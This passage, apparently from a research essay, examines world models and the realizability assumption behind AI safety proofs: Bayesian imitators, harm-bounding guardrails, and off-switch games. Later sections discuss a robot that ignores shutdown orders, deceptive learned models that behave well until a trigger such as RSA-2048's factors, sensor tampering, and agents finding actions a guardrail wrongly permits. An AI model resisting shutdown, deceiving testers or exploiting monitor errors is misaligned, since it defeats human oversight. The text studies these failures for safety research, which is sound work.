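A network trained only to predict the next symbol had therefore kept information about later ones. This is strong evidence of an accurate world model, because a correct belief state is enough to answer any question about the future of the process. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues expect the belief state for language or board games to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could hold at most a compressed version. The method also needs the ideal observer's belief states as the regression target, and nobody can calculate those for ordinary text.

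Shai and colleagues showed that the network represents belief states, but they didn't test whether it reaches them by Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm it might use, in which the attention layers carry out a constrained form of belief updating. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to two agents whose outputs affect each other. If the agents start out uncorrelated, an ideal observer's belief about the pair remains a product of separate beliefs about each agent. For agents with ten hidden states each, this takes 18 free numbers instead of the 99 needed for an arbitrary belief about the pair. The transformers represented the beliefs separately and relied on them to make predictions. This is some evidence that networks can represent interacting agents efficiently, though again for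 small processes that the researchers designed.

### Right about everything that affects a decision

An agent may not need a complete belief about its environment. In Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the standard for a model is whether planning with it gives the right numbers. Many planning methods repeatedly calculate

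$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big],$$

which is the expected reward for following policy π in state s for one step, plus the discounted value v of the state S′ that comes next. A model is value equivalent to the world, for a set of policies and a set of value functions v, if this calculation gives the same result with the model as with the world for every policy and function in those sets.

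Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two doors. The left door leads to office A 45% of the time, to office B 45% of the time and to office C 10% of the time. A delivery is worth 12 points at A, 8 at B and 10 at C, so the left door is worth 10 on average. The right door always leads to a delivery worth 9. The robot's hypothesis class contains three models of the left door, each of which gives one office a probability of 90% and the other two 5% each. The last column shows what happens if a delivery to A later becomes worth only 2 points.

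| Left door | Expected log loss (nats) | Value at first | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.95 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Model that favours A | 1.70 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| Model that favours B | 1.70 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Model that favours C | 2.71 | 10 | 9.5 |

The model that favours C is the worst predictor of the three, but it gives exactly the correct value for the original goal. If we choose a model by log loss, we get one of the other two. With the model that favours B, the robot would take the right-hand door and lose a point per trip. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that the best-fitting model in a class may not be value equivalent even if the class contains one that is, so training on prediction can miss a model that is good enough for planning.

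After the change, the model that favours C still sends the robot left, where it now earns 5.5 points instead of 9. The new goal depends on a different average from the one the model got right.

Letting the planner choose from more policies can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose the building also has a lift that goes nowhere, which the robot has never used. If the model only has to be right about policies that use the doors, it may predict anything about the lift, including a delivery worth 20 points. A planner that later considers every policy will choose the lift because of this error.

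Grimm and colleagues prove that, as we add policies and value functions, fewer and fewer models remain value equivalent, until only the true model is left, or none if the class doesn't contain it. With 10 states and 4 actions, a model of the transitions has 360 free numbers, nine for each pair of a state and an action. Requiring the model to predict one value function's expected value at the next state correctly for every pair generally fixes 40 of these numbers, and nine sufficiently different functions fix them all. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, for a fixed reward, we can instead require only that a model give the correct long-run value of each policy. Many false models can meet this looser requirement even when we include every policy, and planning with any of them still finds the best policy.

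We can test for value equivalence by comparing the rewards the model predicts with those the agent gets, for every policy the planner might choose. If they match, we can justify using the model to plan with those policies for that goal, even if it is wrong about nearly everything else. Grimm and colleagues think this principle explains the success of programs such as MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games with a model trained to predict rewards, values and moves instead of future screens or boards. Kang's continuation-payoff equivalence applies a similar idea to models of an opponent.

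### Right when the task or the world changes

An agent that will receive new goals or work in changed surroundings needs a model that meets a stronger condition. The model must stay accurate under a stated set of interventions and support a stated set of new tasks. We test this by making those interventions and assigning those tasks. A model that passes is safe to use for changes of the kinds we tested.

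*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applies such tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but that is weak evidence that they had learned the map. On a line of five positions, for example, the second and third allow the same next moves, but two steps to the left are possible from the third and not from the second. A network could confuse the two positions and still predict every legal next move from them.

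The paper therefore also checks longer continuations. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same onward journeys. For a network trained on random walks through the city, this held for every pair of routes when the test covered only the next turn, but for only half of the pairs when it covered longer journeys.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* reports that all the navigation networks failed when the researchers added detours. Closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

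For the board game Othello, the result depended on the training data. A transformer trained on randomly played games recovered the true rules by the paper's measures, while one trained on championship games did not. When the researchers replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the network trained on random play still produced nearly perfect games, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Keyon Vafa, one of the researchers, suggests that random play exposes a network to the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid. Unusual moves that would be interventions for a network trained only on expert games are therefore ordinary inputs for one trained on random play. The regression networks that generalised to unfamiliar tasks also needed a wide enough range of training tasks.

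Vafa and colleagues later tested whether networks use the true state of the world when they learn something new. They fine-tuned each network on 100 examples whose labels depended only on the true state, such as the Othello board, and repeated this with 100 arbitrary labelling rules. They checked whether the network gave the same label to inputs with the same state, and different labels to inputs with different states. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, even though it almost always predicted legal moves. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

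These low scores show that the network doesn't consistently generalise from the board when it has few examples. It could still have information about the board, because the same training on Othello helped a great deal on three other tasks that depend on the board. For instance, that training raised the accuracy of judging which player had more pieces from 75% to 96%.

The network was also more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced boards with some wrong squares but the right set of legal moves. This resembles value equivalence, since the networks were accurate about what had mattered for their original task.

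### An orbit without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the planetary network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they ran it on predictions from a simple nearest-neighbour method that had the true masses and distances.

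That comparison favours the nearest-neighbour method, because the network had to infer the masses from the orbits, and a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving the network two correct force values from every test system, so it only had to learn the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals more. That network did no better, and the forces it predicted fell exponentially with distance.

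Even so, accurate forecasts of positions contain part of Newton's law. Three successive positions imply an acceleration, and therefore a force per unit of mass. A physicist could estimate the law from the network's forecasts, much as Newton drew on Kepler's description of the orbits. The network didn't use that information in the new task.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Nothing in the prompt identified the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the rule could be worked out from the data. In the published example prompt, multiplying each of the two forces shown by the squared distance gives the same number to within 0.1%. Models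 like these can state Newton's law when asked, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems and one prompt format, and newer models may well do better.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

The taxi and orbit networks each learned one task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. The proof assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

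The proof treats some of these goals as bets. Suppose pressing a button in a certain state opens a gate with probability 0.35. We give the agent a goal that it can meet either by starting with action a and having the gate open on at most k of the next 20 presses, or by starting with action b and having the gate open on more than k of them. The chance of at most 6 openings is 42%, and the chance of at most 7 is 60%. An optimal agent therefore chooses b for every k up to 6 and a from 7 on. By watching where its choice switches, we learn that the gate opens about 7 times in 20.

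If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, the error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.075 for a transition with probability 1/2. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be highly competent by this definition without knowing how likely rare events are.

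The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, and that the agent is deterministic. It also assumes that the transition probabilities never change, which excludes opponents whose behaviour changes as they learn, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though at every goal length there were some goals the agent failed completely.

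The networks in the taxi and orbit studies weren't competent at many goals, so those results don't conflict with the theorem. The theorem is also consistent with value equivalence, since a single goal leaves much of the model undetermined, but many different goals eventually determine nearly all of it. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't need a world model, even to play perfectly, if it has to reach every goal in the next step.

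An agent that reliably picks the better side of every such bet must, in some sense, have the odds encoded in its policy. The theorem doesn't show that any existing network is that reliable, or that an agent uses this information to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result holds for agents that choose their actions at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. The result also holds when the agent can't fully see the state, even if all states look the same to it.

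Cifuentes considers this last result counterintuitive and attributes it to how the goals are defined. They refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. They also have no time limit, so wandering at random after the first action is optimal, and the agent needs to know the odds only to choose that first action. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Real agents usually get feedback based on what they or their trainers can observe, so goals about observations may be closer to practice. Cifuentes leaves open how much we could recover in that case.

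A model that is good enough for every goal in one environment can still fail when someone alters the environment. Richens and colleagues show that, while the environment stays the same, an agent doesn't need to represent which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Suppose the pressure in a boiler and the needle on its gauge always rise together. The agent can plan for any goal if its model captures how its actions affect the pair. If somebody jams the needle, the model must also capture that the pressure moves the needle and not the reverse. Otherwise the agent may infer that the pressure has stopped rising.

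## Which safety arguments assume realizability, and can the assumption be tested on a network?

Some proposals for safe AI try to protect against hidden errors, such as a wrong model of a boiler gauge, by keeping many models and acting on the most cautious plausible one. This protection depends on one of those models being right.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to act like a human demonstrator in a world that never restarts, so a mistake may be permanent. The program starts with a countable class of models of the demonstrator, each with a positive prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator picks an action. At each step it ranks the models by weight and includes a model in a top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those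 ranked above it.

Suppose the three models in the top set assign probabilities of 20%, 15% and 2% to an action. The imitator takes that action on its own with the lowest of these probabilities, 2%. It treats every other action the same way. If the models disagree, the minimums add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

This step of the proof requires the true model to be in the top set. If it is, the minimum probability across the set can't exceed the true probability, so the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If the true model is missing, all the other models could overestimate the probability that the demonstrator would take a disastrous action.

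Cohen and colleagues prove that a true model with prior weight w stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. We can see why from the reciprocal of the model's posterior weight. If the 2/3 coin is the true one for the learner with the 1/3 and 2/3 coins, its reciprocal starts at 2. A head, with probability 2/3, lowers it to 1.5, and a tail raises it to 3, so its expected value is still 2. In general, the expected reciprocal for a hypothesis never rises if the data come from that hypothesis. Jean Ville's 1939 inequality then limits the chance that the reciprocal ever reaches 1/α to at most α/w. If the coin is fair, the expected reciprocal rises to 2.25 after one toss, so this argument fails.

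In a toy test, the imitator took over restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considered 531,441 models, including the true one, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

The theorems guarantee far less than this. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and A the number of actions, the bound is

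$$\mathbb E\sum_t\theta_t^3\ \le\ \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

For the travel agency, the right side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768, so the bound doesn't constrain it. Another theorem limits the probability of any bad event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. With these numbers, that limit is informative over a full run of 32,768 steps only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

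Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They leave approximate realizability to future work, but suggest that the imitator is plausibly safe if the best approximation in the class rarely causes bad events.

The coins show how this can go wrong. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the imitator considers only the 1/3 and 2/3 models, again with α = 10⁻¹⁴. While both models are in the top set, the imitator asks for help a third of the time. The answers form a random walk. Once heads or tails is 47 ahead, which takes about 2,200 questions on average, the less favoured model drops out of the set. With one model left, there is no disagreement to trigger a question, so the imitator never asks again, never gets data that could correct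 it, and keeps choosing one side two thirds of the time.

### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the same top set to decide whether to block an agent's actions. They compare the set to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

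Each theory τᵢ gives a probability to the data Z and to harm H from a proposed action x. Let τ* be the true theory and w its prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

$$P(H\mid x,\tau^*,Z)\ \le\ \max_{i\,\in\,\text{top set}}P(H\mid x,\tau_i,Z),\qquad\text{if }\alpha<\delta w .$$

If w is 1/1024 and δ is 1%, α must be just under 10⁻⁵. A guardrail can then block any action for which the right side exceeds a chosen threshold. The argument assumes that w is greater than zero.

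For independent data, a simpler rule that doesn't require α uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. The true theory eventually has the largest posterior weight, though the result doesn't give a time by which this happens. From then on, another theory can have the largest product only if its harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's.

Bengio and colleagues note that if the truth is missing, the posterior still concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from it. This doesn't guarantee the harm bound, because the closest theory may be wrong about harm. Suppose an action causes harm 1% of the time, and an unrelated, harmless detail is present half the time. One theory is right about the detail but puts the probability of harm at 0.01%. The other is right about harm but gives the detail a probability of 35%. Their divergences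 from the truth are 0.036 and 0.047 nats respectively, so the evidence gradually favours the theory that understates the probability of harm a hundredfold. With α = 10⁻⁵ and equal prior weights, the theory that is right about harm typically drops out of the top set after about a thousand observations.

Realizability holds in the paper's experiment. An agent chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on ten hidden bits, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. The prior gives equal weight to all 1,024 settings of the bits. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. The theorem gives no guarantee in this game unless α is below 1/1024, so even when realizability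 holds, getting the guarantee can mean blocking almost every action.

Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to derive bounds from partial theories, so that the prior wouldn't need to include a correct model of everything. Infra-Bayesian laws are meant to serve a similar purpose. In 2025, Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system that would use neural networks to approximate a posterior over theories and could serve as a guardrail for other systems.

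### A robot that ignores the off switch

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a robot uncertain about what its user wants has a reason to let the user switch it off, because an order to shut down is evidence that continuing would be bad. In related work, Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that if such a robot's posterior over the user's preferences is correct, it disobeys only when disobeying helps the user in expectation.

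Carey (2017) shows how much depends on that proviso in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot learns a person's goals from the person's behaviour. In Carey's game, shutting down is worth 0 to the user and continuing is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the user knows which. A correctly programmed robot ordered to shut down becomes nearly certain that θ is 1 and continuing is worth −50, so it obeys.

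In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that continuing is worth 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, so shutting down is not the better choice under any hypothesis in the robot's class. The robot expects people to give random orders occasionally and can only interpret the shutdown order as one of those, so it continues, even though its prior over θ is correct. The user loses 50 points to the faulty robot in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 points per game, and can never gain more than 2.

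Carey adds that, with a trivial change to the example, a wrong prior produces the same failure. If the robot has the right formula but gives θ = 1 a prior probability of zero, it always values continuing at 2 and again takes the shutdown order for a slip.

Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders helps in this game, but not if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey would like shutdown to depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and to keep working when the prior and the reward function are wrong. The rest of the system would also need to have no incentive to disable the module.

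### Does the premise matter for neural networks?

The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the imitation result as a way to limit what a mesa-optimizer could do. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that pursues its own goals. A malign one might predict well until a false prediction would serve those goals.

One commenter on the post objected that the guarantee can require too many questions. Suppose there are N equally likely models, one true and the rest malign, and N decisions to make. On one decision, all the malign models favor the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single malign model wrongly rules out the correct action. Every decision therefore has one model disagreeing with all the rest, so the imitator can't tell which decision is the dangerous one and needs help on all N. The number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w, whereas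 a Bayesian's total log loss grows only with ln(1/w).

A co-author of the paper agreed but thought the example unrealistic because early observations would normally rule out a large share of the false models at once. Another commenter sketched a rule for deterministic demonstrators that needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/w questions, where ε is the maximum total prior weight of malign models. The first commenter accepted the sketch but thought ε/w might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

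Others in the discussion disagreed about whether realizability is the main obstacle for networks. One participant argued that it is, because any learning method that works well must approximate Bayesian updating for some rich prior, and gradient descent isn't fundamentally different from this. Training from several random starts might then produce several plausible models. The participant also proposed training a network on artificial environments drawn from a broad prior, with a reward for accurate predictions and none for asking a human. If the real world is like one more draw from that prior, the network can't distinguish it from training, and a low failure rate in training carries over. Anyone who still expects the network to fail must therefore doubt that the real world is like such a draw, which means doubting realizability.

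The opposing participant argued that the imitator is safe because it tracks a huge number of models and the true one can block any action. But gradient descent produces only one model, the easiest to find among those that perform well. Even if the space contains a true model, a deceptive one may be easier to find and behave identically in training. Training several networks may not help, because networks trained in the same way tend to make similar errors. A useful system will also probably see text from the internet, which can reveal whether it is still in training.

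Part of this disagreement was about definitions. The opponent agreed that realizability would be the difficulty if it meant that we can treat the real world as a draw from the prior, but doubted that this assumption was practical. The stronger definition makes a large difference. Suppose a network fails in one in a million artificial environments drawn from the prior. If the real world is also a random draw from that prior, the network has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in it. If the real world is instead a particular environment with weight w in the prior, the training result limits the probability of failure only to 10⁻⁶/w, which is no limit unless w is above one in a million.

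The proof about the imitator requires that the true model have positive weight and that the learner keep it in the top set, the group of models under consideration. The second requirement is the more immediate problem for current networks, because a single trained network has no top set, whatever functions its architecture can express.

In a separate exchange, one of the imitation paper's authors suggested that if no hypothesis is exactly true, we could reason about the best realistic and benign one instead. A critic replied that this again assumes realizability, because there may be no single best hypothesis, and the posterior can alternate between rivals forever. The fair coin is such a case. Exact ties are rare, but having a unique best hypothesis doesn't restore the guarantee. If the demonstrator chooses heads 51% of the time, the 2/3 model is the better of the two, but the imitator still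 has about a 13% chance of discarding it for good. If the model were true, that probability would be at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

### What tests can rule out

Tests can show that a particular model is wrong, or put an upper bound on how often it is wrong on inputs like those in the test, but they can't show that the network's hypothesis class contains the truth.

Held-out data gives the most direct limit on a network's error rate. If the network makes no mistakes on a million independent test cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below three in a million, which still allows 3,000 mistakes in a billion uses. If some kind of input is 100 times as common in use as in the test, the limit for mistakes on that kind of input is 100 times higher. If the test never includes that kind of input, it sets no limit on those mistakes.

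A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Clear miscalibration shows that its forecasts aren't the true probabilities. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and know very little. If it rains every second day, someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but has missed the pattern.

Posterior predictive checks can find patterns that a model misses, but only if we choose a statistic that those patterns affect. We generate artificial data from the fitted model and check whether the real data look unusual in comparison. For example, Nachbar's players each think that the other is tossing a coin. A's first 15 moves contained eight heads, which is typical of a fair coin, so a check on the number of heads would find nothing wrong. A check on repeated moves would reveal the problem, because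 A repeated its previous move 12 times out of 14, and a fair coin produces at least that many repeats only 0.6% of the time.

Another test is to retrain a network several times from different random starts and compare the results. If the forecasts differ, at most one of them is right. Agreement is less informative. Let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of two independently trained networks on the same input, and f* the right output. Then

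$$\mathbb E(f_1-f_2)^2=2\operatorname{Var}(f),\qquad \mathbb E(f-f^*)^2=\operatorname{Var}(f)+\big(\mathbb E f-f^*\big)^2 .$$

Disagreement measures the variance but not the last term, which is the error the networks share. A misspecified class often causes such errors. The learner that fitted straight lines to y = x² from measurements at the two ends would get the same flat line every time, with an error of 1 in the middle.

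Testing networks in deliberately unfamiliar environments can reveal errors they share, as the street closures did for the taxi networks. But a network that passes may still fail under a change that nobody tried, and testers can't produce some changes. The standard example in the forum discussion is a model that behaves well until it is given the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Testers can't supply those factors because nobody is known to have factored the number.

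A test can also miss some errors because of how it records the results. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot first obey its user, then act independently only if its model has predicted the user's choices accurately. Carey describes a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The user always chooses the good one, so the robot's predictions seem perfect, but once it acts independently it always performs the bad one.

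Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether a sensor records it. The theories agree on all data while the sensor works, so more data of the same kind can't separate them. A tester could separate them by tampering with the sensor. Bengio and colleagues instead suggest counting tampering as a harm, so that a guardrail whose top set includes both theories could block the first attempt to tamper.

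### Replacing the truth with a measured error

We can restate such arguments with a measured error instead of an exact truth. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and an imitator, acting without help, picks the wrong action in a share ε of the situations that the demonstrator meets. Until the first mistake, events unfold exactly as they would have under the demonstrator, and the probability of a mistake within T steps is at most Tε. For any bad event B,

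$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B)\ \le\ P_{\text{demonstrator}}(B)+T\varepsilon .$$

No hypothesis class appears in this bound. If the imitator made no mistakes in a million independent test situations, ε is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁶. If so, the imitator adds at most 3 percentage points to the risk over 10,000 steps. With ε at 3 × 10⁻⁶, the bound exceeds 1 after about 330,000 steps. The bound also can't rule out that the imitator will cause a catastrophe that the demonstrator would never cause. The original imitator would never cause one on its own while the true model was in its top set. We also have to measure ε in situations like those the demonstrator will meet in use.

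After its first mistake, the imitator may face situations that the demonstrator never meets, where the error rate ε doesn't apply. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell that limits the mistakes in an episode of T steps to T²ε. A better training method reduces this limit to Tε if mistakes are recoverable. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the two limits are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes. Both results require an environment that restarts after each episode.

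The bound on harm loses more. Suppose the class contains a theory with prior weight w′ that never understates the probability of the next observation by more than a factor of eᶜ, and never understates the probability of harm by more than b. The expected reciprocal of its posterior weight can now rise, but by at most a factor of eᶜ per step. By the same argument as before, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds throughout the first T steps:

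$$P(H\mid x,\tau^*,Z)\ \le\ b+\max_{i\,\in\,\text{top set}}P(H\mid x,\tau_i,Z),\qquad\text{if }\alpha<\delta w'e^{-cT}.$$

If c is 0.001, α must be about 22,000 times smaller over 10,000 steps than in the exact case, and e¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller over a million steps. When α is this small, the top set may include theories that the data have almost refuted, and the guardrail may block almost everything.

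Both c and b are also worst-case limits, while tests usually measure averages. If the theory understates harm by 0.001 on average over the tested actions, it can still understate it by 0.1 for up to 1% of them. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail allows may find those in particular. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit such errors.
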